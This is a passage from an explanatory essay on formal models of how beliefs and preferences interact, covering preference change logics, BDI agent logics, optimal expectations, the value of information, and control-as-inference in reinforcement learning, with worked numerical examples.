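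The shared scale still doesn't reproduce expected utility, because once a loss is implausible enough, making it worse has no effect. Suppose a loss has a plausibility of 0.05 and would now cost a million instead of a thousand. If its probability is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 1,000, so a premium of 5 is a bargain. But the pessimistic value of not buying can't fall below 0.95, however large the loss, so the homeowner still declines the insurance.

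The formulas can also give two options the same value when one is clearly better. If a second policy has the same premium but pays a small bonus after a loss, its pessimistic value is also 0.9, because the minimum depends only on the state without a loss. This tie violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two policies differ only if there is a loss, and in that state the homeowner prefers the bonus.

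To construct the shared scale, an observer would have to find out how implausible a loss must be before the homeowner stops paying the premium. The observer can't learn this from the homeowner's beliefs and ranking of outcomes, but can learn it from her choices between acts. Ramsey and Savage also looked for numerical probabilities in such choices.

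## Which preferences change when an agent learns something?

The homeowner's two orders describe her at a single moment. If she learns that a fire has started next door, a loss becomes the most plausible outcome. Her preference between acts then changes from declining insurance to buying it, although she still ranks the worlds as she did before. Lang and van der Torre worked out a logic for changes like this.

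### Old fish

In their main example, a diner wants to eat the sushi on a plate. She then learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. The model needs four worlds:

| World | Preference | Plausibility before the news | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats, and the fish is fresh | Best | High | Low |
| She doesn't eat, and the fish is fresh | Middle | High | Low |
| She doesn't eat, and the fish is old | Middle | Low | High |
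| She eats, and the fish is old | Worst | Low | High |

Lang and van der Torre determine whether she prefers eating to not eating by comparing the most plausible worlds where she eats with the most plausible worlds where she doesn't. Before the news, the most plausible worlds where she eats have fresh sushi, so she prefers to eat. After the news, they have old sushi, so she prefers not to. Her ranking of the worlds stays the same throughout. She still ranks eating fresh sushi first, although she now finds that world hardly plausible.

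The same thing happens in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose eating fresh sushi has a utility of 10, eating old sushi −20 and not eating 0, and the diner gives "the fish is fresh" a probability of 0.9 whether or not she eats. Eating then has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If a warning lowers the probability to 0.1, the desirability of eating falls to −17, although the utility of each world stays the same. If she becomes certain that the fish is old, the desirability of eating falls to −20, which "I eat and the fish is old" already had before she learned anything.

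As with the homeowner's insurance, the numbers can also represent a change that the two orders leave out. If a milder warning lowers the probability of fresh fish to 0.6, eating is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so the diner no longer wants to eat the fish even though she still thinks it is probably fresh.

### Four kinds of preference change

Lang and van der Torre distinguish four sources of preference change, including new information and changes in the world. For example, someone who wants to go for a walk may decide to stay in when it starts to rain. Both before and after the rain starts, she prefers a dry walk to staying in, and staying in to a wet walk. Logicians call the change in her beliefs an update, because she had been right that it was dry and her belief changed to match a change in the world. They call the diner's change a revision, because it corrected a mistaken belief about the fish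 when the world had not changed.

Preferences may also change because the agent's tastes change. Lang and van der Torre borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which someone grows tired of a favourite brand of mustard and starts to like another brand better. Finally, an agent may adopt a new preference directly and adjust the old ones to fit, as can happen when it accepts a command or a friend's suggestion.

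Some cases are hard to classify. Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality, until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery and starts to care more about quality. We could say that the world has changed, because her bank balance is larger, or equally that Alice has changed.

### Which preferences survive the news

Lang and van der Torre proposed eight postulates for preference change caused by new information. Whether a postulate holds depends on how the agent revises her plausibility order and on which lifting she uses: best with best, worst with worst, or the strictest of the three. The table covers six of them, combining the postulates for learning A and learning not-A. Each concerns whether an agent who wants A still wants it after learning the new information.

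| She wants A and learns... | She still wants A if the revision... | Liftings |
|---|---|---|
| that A is true, or that A is false | keeps the order among the worlds where the news is true, and among those where it is false | All three |
| something she already believed | leaves the whole plausibility order unchanged | All three |
| something she already believed, when she had no belief about A | leaves the most plausible worlds unchanged | All three |
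| something she expected both given A and given not-A | keeps the order among the worlds where the news is true, and lowers none of them relative to the rest | All three |
| something she had not ruled out, either given A or given not-A | keeps the order within both groups, and lowers no world where the news is true relative to the rest | Strictest only |

A radical upgrade, which moves every world where the news is true above every world where it is false, meets all these conditions except the one requiring the whole order to stay unchanged. A cruder revision might drop all the worlds where the news is false to a single level. Someone who wanted A and learned that it was true could then stop wanting it, because among the worlds without A, a wonderful but far-fetched one would count as much as the likely ones.

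The other two postulates concern news that only partly settles whether A is true. Suppose a guest who compares worst cases wants fish because he might otherwise get chicken, which he likes better, or tripe, which he hates. If he then hears that dinner will be fish or chicken, he stops wanting fish, because avoiding tripe was his only reason for wanting it.

The following example shows why the last row of the table needs the strictest lifting. Someone is planning a picnic and doesn't know whether it will rain. She ranks a dry picnic first, then a rainy day at home, then a wet picnic, and last a dry day at home. She prefers the picnic to staying home whether she compares the best outcomes of the two options or the worst. Once she learns that it will rain, only a wet picnic and a rainy day at home remain possible, so she prefers to stay home. This change of preference is sensible, and the strictest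 lifting avoids it only because it gave her no preference for the picnic to begin with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a debate over whether someone who wants to be wealthy should still want this after becoming wealthy. It seems natural that they should, but in Jeffrey's theory the desire may no longer apply. In the earlier survival example, the comparison between living and dying disappeared once the person was certain to live. A two-order model can keep rejected worlds at the bottom of the plausibility order, so the agent can still compare them with the others.

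### Learning what one already believed

The postulate about learning something already believed implies that only unexpected information can change a preference. Lang and van der Torre show with a model of four worlds that this can fail. We can apply their model to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In each column, 1 is the highest rank:

| World | Preference | Plausibility before the news | Plausibility after |
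|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't study and passes | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| She studies and passes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| She doesn't study and fails | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| She studies and fails | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A student at first believes that she will study and pass. She would expect to fail if she didn't study, so she prefers studying. She then learns that she will pass, which she already believed. A radical upgrade moves both worlds where she passes to the top of her plausibility ordering, so she now expects to pass even if she doesn't study, and she prefers not to study.

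Probabilities can produce the same reversal. If the four worlds, from top to bottom, have utilities of 10, 8, 0 and −2 and probabilities of 0.02, 0.85, 0.08 and 0.05, the student is 87 per cent sure that she will pass. Studying has a desirability of about 7.4, and not studying has a desirability of 2. Once she is certain of passing, these rise to 8 and 10.

When a student learns that she will pass an exam, whether she should stop studying depends on why she will pass. If the examiners have decided to pass everybody, she can safely stop. If her teacher has predicted a pass because he expects her to study, the prediction gives her no reason to think she would pass without studying, and a preference upgrade that makes her prefer not to study changes too much. She learns "I will pass" in both cases, so no rule based only on that proposition can handle both. The model would have to include the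 reason for the pass.

The third row of the postulate table covers many decisions that are still open, such as the diner's. She considers eating and not eating equally plausible, so if she learns that the fish is fresh, as she had assumed, she still wants to eat. The student's case is different because she already believed that she would study.

### One story, two models

The sushi story is a case of belief change only because the model records whether the fish is fresh. If the model had just two worlds, one where the diner eats and one where she doesn't, the same story would involve a change in her ranking of worlds. Lang and van der Torre therefore hold that whether preferences over worlds have changed depends partly on how fine-grained the language is. Van Benthem and Liu remark in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change* that learning more facts can change one's evaluation of a situation.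 This is compatible with a fixed ranking of worlds if a "situation" leaves some facts open.

We can redescribe the mustard story in the opposite direction. If the worlds include facts about the eater's palate, we can say that she has always ranked eating a mustard she enjoys above eating one she doesn't, and that her palate is what changed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended an extreme version of this approach in 1977, arguing that fixed preferences shared by everyone could account even for addiction and fashion. In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory, an agent instead has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, and her preferences change when different properties start to matter to her. A diner who begins to think about overfishing may turn down fresh sushi without having learned anything new.

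Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe a case that is difficult to redescribe as a change in belief alone. A woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. One day she tastes a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to fish. If her ranking of worlds stayed fixed, it must have included worlds with turmeric soup before she knew turmeric existed. A theorist can add those worlds to the model afterwards, but it is hard to see in what sense she had preferences about them.

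### Evidence for one model or the other

Further choices can sometimes distinguish a change of belief from a change of preference. In another version of Alice's search, she cares more about price than neighbourhood. She prefers a cheap flat in a bad area to a flat of unknown price in a good area, but later switches to the second. She may have learned that it is cheap, or she may have started to care more about the area than the price. To find out, we could offer her a third, expensive flat in a good area. If she has only learned a price, she will still prefer the cheap flat in the bad area to this one, but if her priorities have changed, she will prefer the expensive one.

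We can't tell from this test whether a change in Alice's priorities is a response to news about her wealth. For that we need her conditional preferences. In Richard Bradley's account of belief-driven change, an agent revises how likely she thinks each possibility is, but her preferences given each possibility stay the same. Suppose Alice said before the lottery draw that she would put quality first if she won. Her new priorities then follow from her old preferences and the news. If she sincerely said that she would keep looking for a bargain even if she won, and now she doesn't, the news alone can't explain the change. She may, however, have been bad at predicting what she would want.

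*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) compares an agent whose taste evolves with one who gradually learns what her fixed taste is. Their choices in a single period can be identical, but their choices over time, including choices between menus of future options, can distinguish them. For example, suppose someone has never tried a certain mustard and thinks she is equally likely to enjoy it to degree 10 or degree 0. She values it at 5 now and expects, on average, to value it at 5 after trying it. If she is only learning, she can't expect her valuation to rise or fall on average. Someone whose taste is changing can expect to tire of her present brand, so she may buy a jar of it today and order a different brand for next month.

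### Revising preferences directly

Hansson's 1995 theory deals with changes that start from a preference. He modelled it on AGM, a theory of belief change named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, an agent accepts a new belief and gives up as few old ones as consistency allows. Hansson describes four operations: adopting a preference, dropping one, adding an alternative to the set being compared, and removing one.

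Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates the first operation with three restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, so at least one of her other preferences has to go. She has three options:

| New order, best first | Old pairwise preferences reversed |
|---|---|
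| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Hansson's theory excludes the last option because it changes more than necessary. Grüne-Yanoff defends this conservatism by arguing that changing preferences takes effort, that old preferences preserve the results of past thinking, and that long-term plans depend on stable preferences. He allows that a good reason can override it. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, coming to like one less may be a reason to like the other less, which favours the last option.

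Bradley's theory answers a different question. If an agent's tastes change and her beliefs don't, the new desirability of a proposition X is

V*(X) = V(X) + Σ [V*(A) − V(A)] × P(A | X)

where the sum is over a set of mutually exclusive possibilities A, one of which must be true. Suppose someone's favourite mustard loses 4 units of desirability for her, and a café uses that brand in three quarters of its sandwiches. A sandwich from the café then loses 4 × 0.75 = 3 units. But the formula needs the new desirabilities of all the possibilities as input. For the restaurants, those are exactly what the diner is trying to work out, so Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the theory can't choose between her three options.

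Minimal change still leaves two options tied. Haret and Wallner (2021) prove in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* that an agent who obeys their postulates revises as if she had ranked the comparisons that make up her original order. If the diner is more attached to "Afghan over Bangladeshi" than to "Bangladeshi over Chinese", she keeps the first and ends up with the order Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi.

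### Letting beliefs and preferences interact

Cadilhac and colleagues object that Hansson's theory leaves out beliefs, so it can't explain why the sushi eater changes her mind. Lang and van der Torre's logic has the opposite limitation. Its ranking of worlds is fixed, so it can't represent someone who simply stops liking Afghan food. To cover both cases, Cadilhac and colleagues represent preferences as a network that records what an agent prefers on each question and which other questions that preference depends on.

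One of their rules specifies when a belief should change a preference. Suppose a shopper prefers going to the shops by car rather than by bus, then hears that the car parks are full. She normally switches to preferring the bus if taking it makes it more likely that she gets to the shops, and if utility times probability is now higher for shopping by bus. For example, if shopping by car has a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.3, and shopping by bus has a utility of 7 and a probability of 0.6, the products are 3 and 4.2, so she switches.

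The rule holds only "normally" because the network records that she prefers the car, but not by how much. She could also give shopping by bus a utility of 4, which makes its product 2.4, and still prefer the car. The rule also uses the probability that she goes shopping by bus, which is low for someone who rarely takes buses, however reliable they are. A habit of driving therefore counts in favour of the car, which seems wrong.

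In this theory, an agent's preferences can also change without her learning anything new. A smoker who wants a peaceful life decides that peace matters more than cigarettes, though she still craves them. After months without smoking, she finds that she has come to dislike it. When a new preference conflicts with old ones, the agent gives up as few old ones as possible. If there is a tie, she gives up those that depend on others. If several options still remain, she keeps only the preferences they have in common. The restaurant diner would keep her new preference for Chinese over Afghan food and have no preference about Bangladeshi food.

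Before deciding what to do, the agent also uses her beliefs to exclude outcomes she thinks she can't achieve. A terminally ill person can therefore go on preferring to be healthy without making plans that depend on it.

*Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (2025) starts from an agent's preferences between options. It represents the agent by the options it finds desirable, and treats learning that an event has happened as a revision under axioms that correspond one to one with the AGM axioms for belief revision.

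### When only the comparison changes

A preference between propositions can change even if both orders stay the same, because the agent may switch to a different lifting. Chang (2026) uses this in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* to explain an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the first programme if the description mentions survivors, and the second if it mentions deaths. Under both descriptions, they rank saving 600 above saving 200, and saving 200 above saving none. On Chang's account, they compare the programmes by their worst outcomes when the description mentions survivors, and by their best outcomes when it mentions deaths.

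Chang proves that a change in the ranking of worlds can't have the same effect as a change of lifting. Any reasonable lifting compares two propositions that are each true in only one world exactly as the agent ranks those worlds. A change in the ranking would therefore alter some of these comparisons, while a change of lifting would not. To explain the experiment by a new ranking, we would have to say that some people prefer saving 200 lives to saving 600.

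The theorem doesn't exclude an explanation in terms of belief, because Chang's models have no plausibility order. Lang and van der Torre's rule would produce the same reversal with a fixed lifting if talk of deaths made "everyone survives" seem the most plausible result of the gamble, and talk of survivors made "no one survives" seem the most plausible. But the participants were told the same odds under both descriptions, so a change of lifting is the more natural explanation.

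## What limits do beliefs and goals place on each other?

The diner stopped wanting the sushi when she learned that the fish was old. A belief can also rule out a goal, since nobody can sensibly plan for something they are sure is impossible. Computer scientists who design artificial agents have tried to state such limits exactly. People take a dimmer view of letting what an agent wants influence what it believes, but this is only partly justified.

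### Beliefs, goals and intentions

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics model an agent by these three attitudes. They build on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 argument that an intention is a partial plan the agent is committed to, and that it can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) nevertheless defines intentions by how an agent's beliefs and goals develop over time. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a separate attitude.

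Both theories deal mainly with goals, which are the desires an agent has chosen to pursue. An agent's goals must be consistent, though its desires may conflict. The agent has a set of belief worlds and a set of goal worlds. It believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds, and its goals are whatever is true in all its goal worlds.

Cohen and Levesque's realism condition requires every goal world to be a belief world. An agent therefore can't have something as a goal if it is sure that it won't happen, because it happens in none of the agent's belief worlds. But whatever is true in all the belief worlds is also true in all the goal worlds, so everything the agent believes is also one of its goals. For example, an agent that believes the sun will rise tomorrow also has the sunrise as a goal.

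Cohen and Levesque treat a world as a single line of events, while Rao and Georgeff treat it as a tree whose branches are the courses of events still open. Cutting some branches from a belief world leaves a smaller tree, which can serve as a goal world. Rao and Georgeff's condition, strong realism, requires every belief world to have a goal world made this way, so the agent must believe that it could achieve its goals. There may also be goal worlds that don't come from any belief world. If the sun doesn't rise in one of them, the sunrise is not a goal, even if the agent believes the sun will rise.

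### The dentist

Both papers discuss a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, expects the filling to hurt, and doesn't want the pain. Because she intends to have the filling, all her goal worlds contain one. Under Cohen and Levesque's condition, these are also belief worlds, and every belief world with a filling contains pain, so pain is one of her goals.

Cohen and Levesque try to avoid implying that a patient who intends to have a tooth filled also intends the pain she expects. They do this by requiring an intended goal to persist over time. According to Rao and Georgeff, this works only if the patient at some point stops believing that the filling will hurt. If she always believes it, the theory still implies that she intends the pain.

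Strong realism avoids this with two goal worlds. The first is a belief world without the branches where she stays at home, so it contains a filling and pain. The second doesn't come from any belief world and contains a painless filling. Only the filling is in both worlds, so the filling is a goal and the pain isn't. She can still use her belief about the pain when she plans, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her.

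She can't have avoiding the pain as a goal either. If she did, every goal world would contain a painless filling, including the one taken from a belief world. But she believes that a painless filling is impossible, so no belief world contains one. The logic therefore can't represent her as wanting to avoid the pain, only as not having it as a goal.

Strong realism also requires too much confidence. Suppose she thinks the dentist may be closed today. Then one of her belief worlds has no branch with a filling. No goal world cut from it can have one either, so the filling can't be her goal. Cohen and Levesque's condition allows this goal, because her goal worlds can all be ones where the dentist is open.

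| | Goals she believes impossible? | Must want what she believes inevitable? | Must be sure a goal is achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Allowed | No | No |
| Realism | Excluded | Yes | No |
| Strong realism | Excluded | No | Yes |

Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing one will. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, concede that strong realism captures only a weak form of the thesis, although it solves all the side-effect problems. Cohen and Levesque's theory captures some aspects of the thesis faithfully but doesn't solve all the side-effect problems.

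A two-order model describes the patient better. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) allows an agent to intend something if it is true in all the best worlds, the agent's knowledge doesn't rule it out, and the agent doesn't already believe it. The last condition excludes the sunrise, which the agent already believes will happen. Before the agent does intend something, it must also have adopted a plan that it believes it can carry out and that will bring the thing about.

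Suppose the patient thinks a painless filling is very unlikely but possible, and ranks it first. Her preferences then allow her to intend both to get a filling and to avoid pain, but she has a plan only for the filling, so that is all she intends. Her wish to avoid pain remains in her preference order. The solution fails if she knows that fillings always hurt. The model then contains no world with a painless filling, and the best remaining world may be one with a filling and pain, since the alternative is years of toothache. If her plan lists pain among its effects, she may count as intending the pain after all.

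Beliefs also determine when an agent should give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, and a single-minded one, which also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent gives up when the intention is no longer among its goals. If the only dentist in town retires, a blindly committed patient will keep trying to get her filling from that dentist. *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (Souza, Moreira and Vieira, 2019) describes an agent that keeps as many of its plans as still make sense when its beliefs change. Such a patient would drop the plan to visit this dentist but still want the filling.

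### When belief and desire conflict

The BOID architecture, named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, sorts agents by which attitude takes priority in a conflict. *The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. Someone thinks it will rain, believes she will get wet if it rains, and would like to stay dry. If her beliefs override her desires, she is a realistic agent: she concludes that she will get wet and so cannot adopt the goal of staying dry. If her desires override her beliefs, she starts from her desire to stay dry and has to reject the conclusion that she will get wet, which is wishful thinking.

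Other orderings give other types of agent. A stable agent puts intentions above desires, so if it intends to catch a plane, it won't take the nap it would like. An agent that puts obligations above desires will work when it has to, even if it wants to go to the beach.

Letting a belief override a conflicting goal is sensible only if the belief already accounts for what the agent can do. If the person in Thomason's example owns an umbrella, "if it rains, I'll get wet" describes what will happen if she does nothing, so it shouldn't stop her from trying to stay dry.

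Boella and colleagues argue that goals can rationally influence belief when the evidence doesn't favor one option over another. For example, a politician believes that a liberal economic policy reduces unemployment, that government spending also reduces it, and that lower unemployment would get him re-elected. A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that the liberal policy won't get him re-elected. He must give up either his belief that the policy reduces unemployment or his belief that lower unemployment would get him re-elected, and he has no evidence about which is false.

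He wants his economic theory to be true, but keeping it for that reason would be wishful thinking. Boella and colleagues instead compare what he would achieve by keeping each belief. If lower unemployment wins elections, he will increase spending and be re-elected only if he keeps that belief. If it doesn't, he can't be re-elected whichever belief he keeps. He should therefore keep the belief about elections. This reasoning assumes that his choice of belief doesn't affect which belief is true.

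If increasing spending might get a politician re-elected and has little downside for him, that is a good reason to increase it, but a weaker reason to believe that it will work. He could give success and failure a probability of one half each and still increase spending. Boella and colleagues have in mind an agent that stores a single set of beliefs to save time. Such an agent can't hedge in this way, so its "belief" is partly a decision about which possibility to prepare for.

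### Beliefs chosen for pleasure

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) gives preferences a much larger influence on beliefs. In the model, people enjoy looking forward to good things, so someone who overestimates her chances is happier while she waits, but she also makes worse decisions. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that maximize her average well-being over her life, counting both effects.

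In the simplest case, an investor makes a choice today and receives the result tomorrow. Leaving out discounting, her well-being is

W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u]

where Ê[u] is her expected utility by her own probabilities, which she enjoys today as anticipation, and E[u] is her expected utility by the true probabilities. She chooses her investment to maximise Ê[u]. Her beliefs are optimal if they maximise W.

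Suppose she can stake any fraction of her wealth on a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, and the true probability of winning is 0.6. Let her utility be 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of her final wealth to her initial wealth, so that breaking even is worth 0. If she believes she will win with probability q, where q is at least one half, her best stake is a fraction 2q − 1 of her wealth.

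| Her probability of winning | Stake | Anticipation, Ê[u] | Result, E[u] | Well-being, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 22.2 | −11.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 36.8 | −29.1 | 3.8 |

Her optimal belief is about 0.82. Some optimism is always worthwhile here, because a small error barely lowers her expected result. Raising her probability from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.43 to her anticipation and takes only about 0.02 from her expected result, since a stake of 22 per cent is nearly as good as the best one. At 0.90 she bets so much that the losses outweigh the extra pleasure.

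Brunnermeier and Parker use the model to explain why people buy lottery tickets, save too little and bet against each other. They also cite evidence that people are most optimistic when mistakes do them little harm, and that people whose mistakes matter more, such as weather forecasters, predict very accurately. This evidence supports the model as psychology, but it doesn't show whether such beliefs are rational.

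The obvious objection is that optimal expectations needn't be based on evidence. Suppose the investor has already placed her stake and can't change it. Optimism can no longer lead her to bet badly, so her optimal belief is that she is certain to win, whether the true probability is 0.6 or 0.01. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that in their model such beliefs are "chosen without any direct relation to reality", except that she can't believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. They suggest that a more complicated model could penalise beliefs that are far from the truth.

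The agent updates her probabilities by the standard rule as she learns more, but her starting probabilities are chosen for their effect on her well-being. She also has to be unaware of this, because she would have no reason to trust her estimate of 0.82 if she knew it came from a process that balances pleasure against harm. The process needs the true probability of 0.6 to calculate the harm, so something in her must be tracking the evidence even though her belief isn't.

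Brunnermeier and Parker argue that an inaccurate belief can make someone better off if the pleasure of anticipation counts. The common defence of accurate beliefs, that they lead to the best results, leaves out this pleasure. But a belief can be good for her without being supported by her evidence. A bribe to believe something, for example, would make the belief profitable without giving her any evidence for it.

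### When it pays to look

An agent's goals can legitimately affect which evidence it collects. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will use it well. The walker from the first section, for example, carries her umbrella if she decides without looking at the sky. Carrying it is worth −2, getting soaked −10, and walking dry with her hands free 0.

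Her probability of rain is 0.6 under dark clouds and 0.1 under a clear sky:

| What she sees | Probability | Carry | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds | 0.4 | −2 | −6 | Carry, −2 |
| Clear sky | 0.6 | −2 | −1 | Leave, −1 |

Looking first is worth 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.4, which is 0.6 better than not looking. The general proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the information, the agent must pick one act for all the things it might have learned. With it, the agent can pick the best act for each, and it can always pick the same act every time. The information therefore can't make it worse off in expectation:

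Σ P(e) × max EU(act given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(act given e)

where the sums run over the possible pieces of evidence e, and each maximum is over the available acts.

If the walker minds a soaking much less, so that its utility is only −2.5, she leaves the umbrella at home whatever the sky looks like. Even under dark clouds, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × (−2.5) = −1.5, which is better than carrying it. Looking at the sky is therefore no longer worth anything to her, but dark clouds would still raise her probability of rain to 0.6. An agent's goals can affect which evidence is worth gathering without changing how that evidence affects its beliefs.

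Good's theorem assumes that getting information doesn't itself lower the agent's utility. If looking at the sky lowered the walker's utility by more than 0.6, she shouldn't look. The theorem can also fail if the agent's acts affect the states. This often happens when other people are involved, since an opponent who knows what the agent has learned may respond in a way that hurts her. Finally, the theorem assumes that information matters only through the choices it improves. If Brunnermeier and Parker's investor learned the true probability of winning, her expected result would improve from −11.2 to 2.0, but she would lose so much pleasant anticipation that her well-being would fall from 5.5 to 2.0.

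### Thinking about what one wants

Good's agent is unsure about the facts but knows its own utilities. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the result to an agent that is still working out what it values. In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first they see only two possibilities, sharing the orange and fighting over it, and each considers the two equally good. On reflection, the arborist realises she wants the seeds, and the baker realises he wants the rind. Sharing could mean giving her the fruit and him the rind, or the reverse, and the first is better for both.

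London and Mohseni model this as a refinement of an act, using Jeffrey's theory because it lets an agent divide any proposition into more specific ones. The agent splits act A into two versions that it hasn't considered before. It doesn't yet know what utilities, u₁ and u₂, it will give them, or how probable it will consider each version, p₁ and p₂. They make two main assumptions:

- The present utility of A equals the utility the agent expects A to have after reflection, which is the average of u₁ and u₂ weighted by p₁ and p₂.
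- The agent is genuinely uncertain about the result, in a sense that gives an exact tie between u₁ and u₂ a probability of zero.

If A is one of the agent's best acts, refining it raises expected utility. Before reflection, the agent can only choose A, whose expected utility is the average of its two versions'. Afterwards it can choose the better version, which exceeds that average because the two are unequal. This gain is strictly positive, whereas Good's theorem shows only that information can't lower expected utility, since the agent may learn something that doesn't change its choice.

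Suppose sharing and fighting are each worth 5 to the arborist. She thinks the two ways of sharing are equally probable. If she reflects, she expects to give each a utility between 2 and 8, with every value equally likely and the two utilities independent. The expected average of the two utilities is 5, as the first assumption requires, but the expected value of the larger one is 6. She can also still fight if both ways of sharing turn out to be worth less than 5, which raises the expected value of her best option to 6.25. Reflection is therefore worth 1.25 to her, and she should reflect if she would lose less utility than that by doing so. London and Mohseni show that when each further refinement brings a smaller gain, the agent should continue until the next gain would be smaller than the utility lost in obtaining it.

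Reflection may also remove a dilemma. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and more compassionate than saying nothing. They then don't need to decide how much each value matters. Under certain assumptions, the theory guarantees some chance of finding such an option, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The result extends to some conflicts between two people, where Good's theorem can fail. If one player's gain is always the other's loss and one of them refines an act, each player's expected payoff is higher in the best equilibrium of the new game than it was before. This assumes that the refinement changes the two players' payoffs independently, which isn't true in chess or poker, where the rules ensure that any new move that helps one player hurts the other.

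How much of this is learning about values is debatable. The arborist may have wanted the seeds all along and just noticed a new way to get them. The theorem also measures the gain by the agent's utilities after reflection, and its assumptions don't guarantee that these reflect better judgement than the old ones. If the arborist's new utilities reflected only her mood that afternoon, they could still have an expected value of 5 and almost never be equal, so the calculation would still give a gain of 1.25. She would pick whichever option appealed to her most at the time and think it worth 6.25 on average, but by her settled judgement it would be worth no more than before. For the gain to be real, she needs some reason to think that reflection makes her a better judge of what she wants.

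## Can an artificial agent's goals be written as probabilities?

The arborist had one function for how probable things were and another for how much she wanted them. Computer scientists usually build artificial agents the same way. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training them, a designer assigns a number called a reward to each thing the agent might do, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward serves as the utility, and the agent's predictions are separate. But there are good algorithms for reasoning with probabilities, and to use them for choosing actions too, as researchers would like to, they have to express the goal itself as a probability.

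### Pretending to have succeeded

Control as inference does this with an imaginary observation. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to the agent's model a variable O, which is true if the agent acted optimally. The higher the reward r for an act, the more probable O is:

P(O | act) ∝ exp(r(act) / τ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the temperature τ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The agent then supposes that it has observed O, and calculates which act it probably performed. By the definition of conditional probability,

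P(act | O) = P(O | act) × P(act) / P(O)

If the agent starts by giving every act the same probability, P(act) cancels, and

P(act | O) = exp(r(act) / τ) / Σ exp(r(b) / τ)

where the sum runs over all the available acts b. The agent picks an act at random with these probabilities. With a temperature of 1, it chooses an act that pays 1 over an act that pays 0 about 73 per cent of the time. With a temperature of 0.1, it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

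The exponential of a reward can serve as a probability only if the reward is not positive, because no probability can exceed 1. The designer can always meet this condition by subtracting the largest reward from all of them, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the exponential as a modelling assumption that nobody has derived from first principles. It is convenient because it turns the sum of rewards over successive steps into a product of probabilities. Once goals are written as probabilities, any new technique for approximate inference becomes a candidate method for training agents.

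### A gamble that looks good in hindsight

The method works well if the agent knows exactly what each act will lead to. It goes wrong when the results depend partly on chance. Suppose a safe act pays 1, and a gamble pays either 3 or −10 with equal chance. The gamble's expected reward is −3.5. To find P(O | gamble), the agent averages the exponentials of the two possible rewards:

| | Safe act | Gamble |
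|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | −3.5 |
| Weight from conditioning on O | exp(1) = 2.72 | ½exp(3) + ½exp(−10) = 10.04 |
| Probability of choosing it | 21% | 79% |

The agent takes the gamble 79 per cent of the time. This rate would be almost the same if the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, because exp(−10) is already almost zero. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the rate to 96 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the agent compares acts only by their best possible outcomes.

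The arithmetic correctly answers the question "Given that things went well, what did I probably do?" People who became millionaires overnight are far more likely than others to have bought a lottery ticket, but buying one is still a poor plan. Supposing success changes the agent's opinion of the world as well as of its own act. Before conditioning on O, the agent gives the gamble an even chance of paying 3. Conditional on O and on having gambled, it gives this a probability above 99.999 per cent. This is wishful thinking, and unlike Brunnermeier and Parker's investor, the agent gets no enjoyment from its optimism.

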